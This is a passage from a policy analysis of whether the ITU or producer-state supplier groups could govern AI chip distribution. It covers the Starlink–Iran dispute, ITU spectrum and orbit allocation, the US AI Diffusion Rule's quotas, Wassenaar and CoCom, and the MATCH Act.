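The two governments argued that Iran had not shown that anyone was using unauthorised terminals. Norway also passed on its operator's view that checking every terminal in the world was impracticable. The Board answered that Starlink had switched off terminals in other countries, including more than 2,500 in one area. It accepted that an operator need not routinely track all its customers. But it held that once a government reports unauthorised use, the operator and the government responsible for its satellites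 have to act as far as they can, which may mean locating the terminals and disabling them remotely.

Norway then replied that it would not enforce the Board's decisions on the operator, because the regulations did not explicitly require it to. By the Board's March 2026 meeting, Norway had stopped responding and the United States was arguing that the Board had exceeded its mandate. The Board rejected that argument and found that Norway had not complied with its obligations, but concluded that it had no authority to suspend the satellites' frequency assignments over this kind of breach. It "strongly" urged both governments to act and decided to raise the problem at the 2027 radio conference. Iran filed a further complaint in June 2026 (*Submission by the Administration of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, ITU, 2026).

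In some ways the Board had an easier job here than a chip regulator would have. It dealt with one operator, which could locate its own terminals and disable them remotely, whereas most AI chips sold so far do not report where they are. The Board also had a rule to apply and was satisfied that people were breaking it. It still spent three years on the case without getting the terminals switched off.

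This case is a poor guide to the whole system, because Iran restricts its citizens' use of the internet and Western governments have little desire to help it close a way around those restrictions. Most radio disputes are less political. Operators also have their own reason to follow the Radio Regulations, since two stations that use the same frequency in the same place can ruin each other's signals. Chip rules would lack this incentive, because a data centre in one country works just as well if another country has broken the rules and bought a hundred thousand processors.

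Better drafting might remove some of these difficulties. A chip treaty could state explicitly what a government must make its companies do, so that no government could use Norway's excuse. It could also give an ITU board the power to suspend something, but it is hard to see what that would be. Satellite operators want to be listed in the ITU's register of radio frequencies because their entries help protect them from interference. Chip buyers get no benefit from the ITU that it could take away.

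### Adding chips to the treaties

If the present mandate is too narrow, the members can change it. Any member state may propose an amendment to the ITU's Constitution at least eight months before a Plenipotentiary Conference. To pass, the amendment needs votes from two-thirds of the accredited delegations with the right to vote. If 179 states took part, as in Doha, and all of them could vote, it would need 120 votes. Each member has one vote, so the few states that make AI chips and chipmaking equipment could not block an amendment alone. A large coalition of importing countries might well be able to pass one.

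Ratification is the harder part. An amendment takes effect on a date the conference sets, but only between the states that have ratified it by then, however few they are. If thirty importing countries ratified a clause entitling every member to a share of the world's AI chips, it would become law among them. It would not oblige the United States, South Korea or the Netherlands to supply anything unless they ratified it too.

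States also have to accept or refuse each conference's amendments as a single package, so a government that disliked the chip clause would have to reject any other amendments from that conference too. That might push a few reluctant states into accepting the clause, but it seems at least as likely that members would keep such a divisive clause out of the package to protect the other amendments.

Timing is also a problem. The next ordinary Plenipotentiary Conference is in India in 2030, and ratification would follow. Members can call an extraordinary conference sooner, but unless the previous conference has arranged for one, two-thirds of the 194 members (130 states) have to agree.

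Members might instead try to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, which would require a separate world conference. The consent rules for such a revision are more favorable to its supporters. The revision applies provisionally to a state that signs it, unless the state objects when signing. If the state then says nothing for 36 months after the revision takes effect, the ITU treats it as having consented to be bound. A state that never signs can stay out. Because the regulations must conform to the Constitution, opponents of a chip clause could still object that chips are not telecommunication.

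At the last attempt to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, in Dubai in 2012, only 89 of 144 delegations signed the new text. The United States and many European countries refused, largely because they thought it would draw the ITU into governing the internet. States that did not accept the new version remained under the 1988 one, so two versions are now in force among different groups of members. The disputed provisions were fairly mild, and a clause on who may buy AI chips would presumably divide the members more sharply.

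There is little support for another attempt. In June 2026 the Council of the European Union said the EU does not support holding such a conference or making substantive changes to the regulations. The EU's 27 members could not outvote the rest of the ITU, but they include the Netherlands, home of ASML, and a chip treaty could hardly work without Dutch participation.

Taiwan presents a different legal obstacle because it is not a UN member. UN members can join the ITU by acceding to its treaties, but any other state first needs the approval of two-thirds of ITU members. Taiwan would need 130 governments to treat it as a state over Beijing's objections, and only a handful recognise it now. Unless that changes, an amended ITU treaty could not directly bind Taiwan's government.

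### What the ITU does about AI now

ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin told AFP that the world urgently needed the right framework for AI (*Urgent need for 'global approach' on AI regulation*, 2025). The ITU's part in it is mostly practical help and technical standards. Its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which she submitted to the Council in March 2026, describes an internal review that found more than 100 AI activities.

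The ITU's best-known work on AI is AI for Good, a platform it runs with over 50 UN partners to find uses of AI in areas such as health and disaster response. The platform's 2025 summit, held together with another UN event, drew more than 11,000 people from 169 countries. The ITU also trains regulators, teachers and students. In Lesotho, it is working with the UN's food agency on an AI advice service for small farmers.

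The ITU counts over 470 AI standards and related publications, either finished or in preparation. Many concern AI in telephone and data networks. Others cover the environmental impact of AI systems, image compression, and the identity and security of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Governments or companies that wanted an international standard for describing AI hardware would at least find a working process and experienced staff at the ITU.

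One ITU activity, the AI for Good Sandbox, does provide computing. It gives researchers and start-ups shared resources, including computing power, data and models. The ITU, acting as a host, offers a small form of access to chips this way, but it has no say over who may buy their own.

The ITU also collects information that would be useful to a chip regime. In November 2025 it began a new survey of its members' AI policies, infrastructure and training needs. It also helps run two UN bodies set up under a General Assembly resolution: a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. It shares this work with the UN Secretary-General's technology office and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

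None of this is experience in licensing exports or inspecting data centres, and the ITU has little spare money to gain that experience. In her report, Bogdan-Martin asks for additional funds just to continue and expand the existing AI work. The EU wants no nominal growth in the unit used to calculate members' contributions. Each government chooses how many units to pay, so the ITU could not simply bill its members for inspectors.

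### What it could do, and the case for using it

Without any change to its treaties, the ITU could publish voluntary standards for measuring computing power or tracking chips. It could add questions about large data centres to its surveys and publish the answers of governments that chose to reply. It could also host negotiations and, if someone paid for it, train export officials in countries that have few.

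Article 42 of the ITU Constitution also allows members to make special arrangements among themselves on telecommunication matters that do not concern the whole membership. The Secretary-General may act as depositary, which means keeping the signed text and recording who has joined. A group of countries could use this article for an agreement on, for example, reporting cross-border rentals of computing. They would have to argue that renting computing counts as a telecommunication matter, and the agreement would bind only the countries that joined. But they would not need 120 votes, and they could start before 2030.

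A binding quota for producer states, a right for inspectors to enter data centres, or a penalty for selling to a barred buyer would each need new consent from the states concerned. They could give it by ratifying an amendment to the ITU's Constitution or by joining a separate treaty. A separate treaty looks easier, because negotiators could write it specifically for chips, admit only the states they needed, and perhaps word it so that Taiwan could take part, as it does in the World Trade Organization under the name of a customs territory. They could then ask the ITU to do some of the technical work.

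The best argument for involving the ITU is its membership. Its members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). Almost every country that wants to buy AI chips already has a vote there, and these countries might accept limits more readily if they had helped write them. Chip and cloud companies, which have much of the expertise, can join the ITU's technical sectors and help draft standards.

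The ITU also has institutions that would take years to build. It has a permanent staff in Geneva, works in six languages, and has established procedures for electing officials acceptable to governments with very different interests. Bogdan-Martin, an American, won her second term with 164 of 173 votes in the same month that the United States extended its chip controls to rented computing.

That degree of support is rare for any international official, and it would be valuable to a chip regime. But it probably depends on the ITU staying out of decisions like this one. Governments that compete bitterly elsewhere can agree on a radio standard because they all lose if their equipment doesn't work together. If the ITU began to decide which of them could buy AI chips, they would have much more reason to fight over its elections and technical committees, and their disputes could spread to the radio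 and satellite work that every country relies on.

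## Dividing chips by quota, as the ITU divides spectrum and orbits

The ITU already shares out scarce radio frequencies and orbital positions among nearly every country in the world. Two satellites that use the same frequency from neighbouring positions interfere with each other, so governments need a way to settle who transmits on which frequency and from where. This system is the obvious model for anyone who wants the ITU to ration chips.

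Under the ITU Constitution, frequencies and orbits are limited natural resources. Members should use them efficiently, and all countries should have equitable access to them. The ITU concedes in its guide to the satellite rules that efficiency and equity are "not always compatible", and it runs a separate system for each.

### One satellite, from filing to register

Suppose Kenya wants a communications satellite in geostationary orbit, the ring about 36,000 kilometres above the equator where a satellite stays over the same spot on the ground. In most frequency bands the ITU uses a first come, first served system, in which coming first would give Kenya seniority in a series of negotiations.

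In January 2027 Kenya's regulator sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau the planned position, frequencies and power levels. The staff check the file, work out which existing or planned networks the satellite might disturb, and publish the data with a list of the governments affected. (Before a reform in 2015, Kenya would have had to send a separate advance notice and wait six months before taking this step.)

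Other governments then have four months to respond. A government that objects must supply the technical data behind its objection and suggest a solution. For some kinds of network, the ITU takes silence to mean that a government is unaffected. Kenya must negotiate with every affected government that filed before it, and governments that file later must negotiate with Kenya. The earlier filer can't simply refuse, because the rules oblige both sides to make every effort to fit the newcomer in. That might mean lowering the satellite's power or moving it by a degree or two.

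Kenya notifies the ITU of its satellite's frequencies up to three years before service begins, so that they can be entered in the Master International Frequency Register. ITU staff check that the planned use fits the international table of frequencies and that Kenya has finished its negotiations. If the negotiations are unfinished, they return the notice, though in some cases Kenya can resubmit it and get a conditional entry. Once the frequencies are registered, other countries have to take them into account when assigning their own. Access Partnership's *An insight into the ITU filing procedures* describes this protection from interference as theoretical, and Iran's experience with Starlink suggests why.

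Kenya has seven years from the date of its request, until January 2034, to have a satellite at the position that can use the frequencies. The satellite has to stay there for 90 days without a break, and Kenya then has 30 days to report this. If it misses the deadline, it loses its claim and has to start again behind everyone who has filed since.

### Capacity held for every country

Assigning orbital positions first come, first served favours countries that can already pay for satellites. By the time a poorer country can afford one, others may have taken the best positions over its region.

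The members therefore set some frequency bands aside and drew up plans that reserve part of them for each country. Under the plan for broadcasting satellites, a country in Europe or Africa generally has ten channels at one fixed orbital position, and a country in Asia or the Pacific has twelve. Another plan reserves capacity for other communications satellites. A country can take up its reservation whenever it likes, and keeps it even if it never builds a satellite. This gives latecomers a fair chance, but useful spectrum can go unused for decades.

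### Claims on empty orbit

Around 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with about 100,000 people and no satellites, claimed 16 geostationary positions, which it meant to lease to foreign operators. Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that then carried most international satellite traffic, objected that Tonga was speculating in a common resource. Tonga settled for six positions and found paying customers. ITU rules didn't forbid any of this. Filing cost very little, and each filing forced later applicants to deal with Tonga.

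Other governments exploited the same weakness. A preparatory text for the 2015 radio conference, ITU (2015), describes filers who repeated their advance notices every 18 months and others who requested positions every 1 to 3 degrees along parts of the orbit, all in the same frequency band. Each request could remain valid for up to seven years, during which later applicants could not tell whether it would ever lead to a satellite. The industry calls these filings "paper satellites".

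The ITU's members tightened the rules gradually. After a review they ordered in 1994, filers had to name the companies building and launching the satellite. The ITU also began to charge for processing filings. In 1997 countries still had up to nine years to bring a satellite into use, which members later cut to seven. Members added the 90-day test for geostationary satellites in 2012. In 2015 they told ITU staff to investigate when reliable information suggested that a registered satellite wasn't there. That year they also ended the separate advance notice for networks like Kenya's, so there was no longer any reason to repeat it.

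The same problem later appeared in lower orbits. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites, many times the number ever launched worldwide. In 2019, ITU members had agreed that the owner of a large constellation must launch a tenth of it within two years after the seven-year deadline, half within five and all within seven. Even under that rule, a filer can take 14 years to launch all the satellites it filed for.

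### The American quota for chips

The AI Diffusion Rule is still the nearest thing to a quota for chips. It sorted countries into close allies, embargoed states and a capped middle tier. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere, but eased that requirement for some destinations.

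The allies included Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and only ten of the EU's 27 members. Their companies still had to certify that they would meet certain conditions before they could buy chips without a licence. The middle tier included India, Brazil, Poland and Portugal.

Each middle-tier country could hold up to 790 million TPP of advanced chips, counted cumulatively from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap comes to:

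790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

This confirms the figure of about 50,000 that commentators use.

The cap was looser than it sounds, because buyers had two other routes:

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Approved company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
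| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Neither the small orders nor the approved companies' chips counted against the country cap, and several approved companies could build in the same country. By 2027, one such company could have held more than six times the host country's allocation. In practice, the cap limited buyers who wanted more than a small order but had not passed an American security review. One of its stated purposes was to encourage them to seek approval.

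The Commerce Department set the company limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It also barred any big American cloud company approved to build worldwide from placing more than half of its AI computing power outside the United States, or more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

### The objections, and the end of the rule

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails". Nvidia and AMD thought the rule would do the opposite by pushing countries towards Chinese suppliers. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* also quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they might not be able to count on American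 AI. The European Commission complained that the rule downgraded friendly countries to "second-tier status". However, some AI companies publicly supported it, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025).

Völkerrechtsblog raises the legal objection that a middle-tier country had no right to an explanation of its ranking and no forum in which to appeal it. An international body could fix this by publishing its criteria and hearing complaints. These steps would do little to satisfy Nvidia and AMD, which objected to the caps themselves.

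On 13 May 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Holland & Knight report that the department formally removed it only on 19 November 2026, as part of the new rule on remote access. The United States never enforced the country caps, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

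In early 2026 the department drafted a replacement that sorted purchases by size, according to press reports cited in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could have bought them fairly easily. For more than 200,000, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. The department withdrew the draft in March. Fudan's researchers see the draft as an attempt by Washington to trade chips for political and economic alignment. That is a Chinese university's view of American policy, but Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, also worried that the licences might serve as leverage over allies. Any quota that one government sets alone will attract this suspicion.

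### What a state gains by breaking the rules

Even if every state agreed to a chip quota, self-interest would not lead them to comply with it, as it leads most radio operators to follow spectrum rules. Two small tables show how much this difference matters.

Two countries, A and B, both run satellites. Each can keep to its registered frequencies or ignore the register. In the table, A's result comes first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

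| Spectrum | B keeps to the register | B ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the register** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A ignores it** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A strays onto B's frequency, both lose part of their service, and A's payoff falls from 3 to 1. If B is already straying, A only makes things worse by straying too, and its payoff falls from 1 to 0. A does better by keeping to its registered frequency whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so neither needs an inspector to make it comply.

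Now give the same two countries a chip quota, and suppose that they are military or economic rivals.

| Chips | B keeps to its quota | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to its quota** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A exceeds it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps to its quota, A gets 4 by cheating instead of 3 by complying. If B cheats, A still does better by cheating, because it gets 2 instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both countries exceed their quotas and end up with 2 each, though both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

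A penalty can change the result, but it has to be large, and the ITU has no penalty of that kind. Cheating gains a country one extra point whatever the other country does, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed 1. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 4, which is more than a country can gain anywhere in the table.

The first table makes the ITU look somewhat more effective than it is. Some states jam satellite signals on purpose, and in the EU's paper for the Doha conference, the Council of the European Union said it was concerned about interference with satellite navigation. The table also covers only what happens after countries have agreed who gets which frequency. Before that, they compete for frequencies, and a filer who claims more than it needs gains at others' expense. Tonga and later filers exploited this, and ITU members have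 spent three decades closing gaps in the process. A chip quota would have this problem in every part of the system.

The second table makes cooperation look harder than it would be for many countries. Portugal, for example, is not in an arms race and would lose nothing if Chile exceeded its quota. It might keep to its own quota out of habit or to stay on good terms with its suppliers. The dilemma is most severe between the United States and China, whose restraint would also matter most.

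### Rationing at the factory

The best reply to the second table is that buyers can't exceed a quota, however tempted, if nobody will sell them the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. It proposes that governments be able to halt the largest training runs, with tools that include production limits and export controls at supply-chain chokepoints. The same tools could enforce a division of chips among countries. TSMC and its customers know how many advanced chips they make, so officials could compare deliveries with the quotas before the chips left the factory.

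The producers would also be tempted to break the quota, since each would earn more by selling above it. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, often pump more than the quotas they set themselves. But each OPEC member can produce and sell its oil alone. Leading AI chips need American designs, Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and mostly Korean memory, so a government that wanted to oversell would need help from the others. That makes a chip quota easier to maintain than an oil quota, as long as the supply stays this concentrated.

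Control over the supply would not solve every problem with a quota. A chip sold within Malaysia's quota can still end up in China, or a Chinese customer can rent it remotely while it stays in Malaysia. China's own production would fall outside the quota unless China joined. The producers are also the largest users. The Diffusion Rule restricted where American cloud companies could build but did not limit how much computing power the United States could have. Importing countries would presumably ask why a limit should apply only to them, and the producers' control over supply would not justify the difference.

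A quota on importers looks workable as long as a few governments control the supply of chips and want the same thing. An international body could then provide the formula for dividing the chips and keep the accounts, but whether the quota held would depend on the producers.

### What a fair quota would have to settle

The Diffusion Rule gave every middle-tier country the same cap, so Malta could hold one H100 for every 11 people and India one for every 29,000. The obvious correction is to set quotas by population. If the world's 20 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's estimate for May 2026) were divided that way, there would be one for about every 410 people, and India's share would be around 3.5 million.

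The United States has about 4% of the world's people, but five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. A quota that counted existing chips would immediately put the country far over its limit, and it would surely refuse to join. A quota that counted only new chips would preserve its lead for years. The ITU's first-come system also protects early arrivals, but it at least requires satellite operators to keep using what they claimed.

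Not every country could power its share. Under an equal division, Nigeria would be entitled to about 570,000 H100s. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 400 megawatts, close to a tenth of what Nigeria's grid usually delivers, and cooling would add to that. Many of the chips would sit unused in warehouses. Dividing chips by available electricity would avoid this waste but would favor countries that already have plenty of it, such as the Gulf states. It would also not address the demands that developing countries make in these negotiations.

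Need is harder to measure than electricity, because any government can produce a plan that requires more chips. The ITU learned to ask for a manufacturer and a launch contract as evidence. The Commerce Department's Diffusion Rule similarly required an exporter applying for a licence to show a purchase order or an equally firm contract, and the licence generally expired after a year. A chip quota should probably copy both conditions. They make it harder to claim chips for a data centre that nobody intends to build, though they don't prove that a project is worthwhile.

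A treaty could not adopt the Diffusion Rule's treatment of resale unchanged, because a chip stopped counting towards a country's total once its owner resold or relocated it. An international register would have to add the chip to the receiving country's total at the same time, or countries could free up room in their quotas by transferring chips to one another.

States would also have to decide whether a country may sell the part of its quota that it can't use. Tonga earned money from its orbital positions this way, and a poor country might reasonably prefer cash to processors it can't power. Governments let companies trade permits to emit carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. But it matters a great deal who ends up with chips, so each sale would need a security check. Renting raises the same question, and a treaty would have to specify whether rented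 computing counts against the quota of the host country, the tenant's country or both.

A quota set as a fixed number of chips would soon be out of date. The Diffusion Rule's limit for an approved company rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, while the cap for a whole country stayed the same. Negotiators could instead promise each country a percentage of the year's production, so that its allotment would grow with production without a new agreement. Producers would then have to report their output, which outsiders currently have to estimate. The treaty would also need a rule for old chips, since a worn H100 has the same TPP as a new one.

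A compromise based on the ITU's two systems would reserve a modest share of chips for every country and let the market distribute the rest. Although a reserved orbital position can wait thirty years for a satellite without losing value, a reserved chip loses value every year, and someone has to pay for it. The reservation would therefore have to be a right to buy from the current year's production, and it would lapse if the country did not use it. To enforce that right, the producing states would have to make their companies sell, which the United States did not agree to do even in the Diffusion Rule.

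## Restricting sales through a group of producer states

Producer states have far more experience with supplier groups than with quotas, which set how much each country may buy. The members of a supplier group agree on what they will not sell freely and leave the rest to the market. Separate groups cover nuclear materials, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and most dual-use electronics.

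### How a supplier group works

Suppose a German company wants to sell an item on the Wassenaar list to a factory outside the group. The company applies to the German licensing office, which decides under German and EU law, and no other member has a say. If Germany refuses, and the group treats the item as sensitive, Germany notifies the other members within about two months. (Members report refusals of less sensitive items in batches, twice a year.)

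The factory may then try an Italian supplier. The Italian government knows about the German refusal but doesn't have to follow it. If Italy approves essentially the same sale within three years, it only has to tell the other members. The notice is meant to embarrass governments that let their companies make sales another member has refused.

Wassenaar has a small secretariat in Vienna that organises meetings and stores the notices but can't license, inspect or punish anyone. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* (late 2022) counts this among the arrangement's main weaknesses, since members can't use the arrangement to make one another comply.

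The shared list is still useful because a company that exports from several countries faces similar rules in each, and a government with few engineers can copy a list that others have worked out. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which have important chip industries, have adopted similar controls even though they don't belong to Wassenaar.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War the United States and its allies ran a stricter group, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work in Paris in 1950 and tried to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom was formally separate from NATO and was not based on a treaty, though James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls it a NATO body. Nearly all NATO members belonged, along with Japan and eventually Australia.

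A CoCom member that wanted to sell an embargoed item to the Soviet Union had to ask the other members for an exception, and any one of them could block the sale. The United States could therefore stop a French or Japanese company from exporting something that the company's own government was willing to approve.

This veto only worked on sales that governments knew about. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, with controls from Norway's Kongsberg, that could make quieter submarine propellers. The exporters had misdescribed the machines to their own governments. When the sale came to light in 1987, CoCom had no penalty to apply, so the US Congress punished the companies by restricting their access to the American market.

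The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Lewis describes its successor as part of a wider American effort to bring Russia and its former allies into a cooperative international order. Russia was willing to try, and China still produced so little advanced technology that its membership did not seem to matter.

Wassenaar began in 1996 with 33 members. Its founding text says that it is not directed against any state and that the exporting government decides whether to allow each sale. Members therefore gave up the power to block one another's sales, though each can still veto changes to the shared list.

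The loss of the veto over sales soon affected the trade in chipmaking equipment. In the 1990s China launched Project 909, a programme to develop its own semiconductors. According to CSIS, Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive chipmaking equipment before American officials had finished discussing whether to let American companies do the same.

### Why Wassenaar stalled on chips

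CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* reported in late 2024 that adding a technology to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list can take up to three years. The arrangement's 42 members hold only one plenary meeting a year. By comparison, Nvidia needed only weeks to produce a chip that fell below the American threshold of October 2022.

Russia has made agreement within the Wassenaar Arrangement much harder since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Western governments responded to the invasion with broad export controls, including limits on the chips used in Russian weapons, but had to set these up outside Wassenaar because Russia was a member. Russia stays in the group partly to prevent its use against Russian interests, and can veto any addition to the control list that might harm them.

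China, by contrast, has never joined, so it has neither a veto nor any obligations. The members also disagree about whether China is a threat to them. William Reinsch of CSIS has testified that countries find it difficult to agree on what to control beyond a few items such as fissile material and stealth technology. Agreeing on AI chips is likely to be harder than agreeing on fissile material, because both hospitals and armies can use the chips.

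The deadlock also limits individual members, because many have little power to control goods outside the agreed lists. The United States could set its own AI chip threshold in 2022 because Congress had given the Commerce Department much wider discretion.

Wassenaar controls powerful computers using the Adjusted Peak Performance formula, which its members adopted in 2005. But the formula counts 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for weather models and weapons simulations. AI chips do most of their work in 16 bits or fewer, so the formula leaves out the arithmetic that makes them useful for AI.

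### "Wassenaar minus one"

In January 2024, American and EU officials began discussing how the other 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement might proceed without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". Expelling Russia looks impossible because the arrangement has no procedure for it and the decision would need Russia's vote.

The members could instead start a new regime, but many countries' laws refer to the Wassenaar list, so abandoning it would leave gaps in those countries' export controls. CSIS also reports that European governments were wary of a coalition that openly targeted China and could endanger their trade with it.

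Governments have kept Wassenaar and copied one another's additional export controls. France placed advanced semiconductors and quantum computers under national export controls in February 2024. Britain followed in March and Canada in June, and Italy, Spain and Norway also tightened their rules that year. Because the governments acted separately, Russia could not veto the controls.

In September 2024 the United States gave its allies a reason to keep aligning their export controls with its own by creating a licence exception for 24 technologies, including quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. An American company can ship one of these items without a licence to a country with equivalent controls on it, because that country will check any onward export itself. Japan, Australia and nine European countries had adopted or announced similar controls, though not all of them qualified for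 every technology.

Experts cited by CSIS see this licensing system as the future of export controls. It is quick, and a country can join for quantum computers only. But the United States decides alone whether another country's controls are equivalent. If its partners fall behind, it can go back to applying its own law to their companies.

Separate national lists also create problems inside the EU, where goods move freely between members. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, pointed out that a company could move an item from a member state that controlled it to one that didn't, and export it from there. In 2025 the Commission partly addressed this by updating the EU's common list with items that Wassenaar had failed to adopt by consensus.

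### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

For AI chips, the most important national controls outside Wassenaar are those on the machines used to make the chips. ASML has never shipped its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, but it has sold China many of its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print with light of a longer wavelength. The most advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, use a film of water to sharpen the image, and a factory can make still finer patterns by exposing the same wafer several times. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses immersion machines on its 7-nanometre production lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. No Chinese company is known to make equivalent machines in volume.

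In late 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, expected a deal with allies on chipmaking equipment within nine months. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of this equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for its most advanced immersion lithography machines that September. Both governments wrote their rules without naming China. They acted very quickly by the standards of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and each expanded its controls in September 2024.

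Allied rules on maintenance are looser than American ones. American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, even for machines they can no longer sell there (ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*).

This gap may matter more than new sales. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). But without ASML's engineers, Chinese factories would begin to produce more defective chips within 12 to 18 months. A supplier that keeps servicing its machines therefore keeps some influence over their owners, unlike a supplier of chips.

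### Proposals for a successor

CSIS's 2022 paper called for a coalition broader than Wassenaar that would include Taiwan, Singapore and Israel. Its members would agree on a list of controlled technologies, warn one another before exports, and check buyers together. In 2024, CSIS reported that experts were interested in smaller groups modelled on the G7 that would include South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. A small group could keep information confidential and decide quickly, but its members would still have to agree on China, the issue that stalled discussion of "Wassenaar minus one".

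A semiconductor treaty among the producer states would make their promises legally binding. It could state what each government must prohibit, including servicing, and how much notice it must give before withdrawing. For allies, the best argument for a treaty may be that it would also restrain the United States. Under a supplier group's rules, Washington can press the Dutch to give up sales to China and then relax its own controls, as it did for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026. A treaty could require the other members' consent before Washington relaxed its controls.

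The United States would probably dislike such a clause for the same reason, and the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Ratification in several parliaments could take years, and chip thresholds can go out of date within a year.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in the US Congress, would set a deadline for allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking tools. If they missed it, the United States would apply those controls to their companies itself.

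Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026. As introduced, according to Tom's Hardware, it would ban all sales of DUV immersion machines to China. Five Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei) and all their subsidiaries would face a presumption of refusal for other covered equipment, parts and support. Federal agencies would have 60 days to identify the equipment and factories concerned, and the Commerce Department would have 150 days to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and others to adopt equivalent controls. If the department failed to persuade them, the United States would extend its foreign direct product rule to the tools those countries make.

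Listing whole companies closes a gap in the current rules, which apply factory by factory. A Chinese firm can buy equipment for an older plant, where the rules are looser, and later move it to an advanced one. The bill's supporters argue that this happens, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), describes widespread Chinese efforts to exploit gaps in the existing controls.

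By July the bill's supporters were trying to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, a move that Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include all three, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

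An earlier version would have banned ASML and other toolmakers from servicing restricted machines. Negotiators softened this provision, and the version that Scott approved would let toolmakers service the machines with American permission. The United States would still take over a decision that Dutch and Japanese officials now make.

The Dutch government told Politico that the MATCH Act's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The government prefers to decide case by case and to coordinate voluntarily. In early December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

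ASML has a lot to lose from restrictions on sales to China. It earned 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue there in 2025, or about €10.8 billion, though it expects the share to fall to about 20% in 2026. Its finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14% to 15%.

Lewis doubts that the Act will persuade the allies to cooperate. He notes that Wassenaar took almost three years to negotiate, when the United States was on much better terms with Europe. Europe now worries most about Russia, and Lewis argues that Washington cannot spend a year disparaging NATO and then expect help with China. He thinks European governments might restrict sales to China because Chinese exports threaten their industries, but not in response to American threats.

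The Act could still work without goodwill. ASML can't easily defy the foreign direct product rule, since its machines depend on American components, including light sources made in San Diego. But CSIS warned in 2022 that foreign companies might "design out" American technology to escape American law, and each use of the rule gives them more reason to do so. ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, said that alternatives to some American tools already existed in Japan and Europe.

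### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

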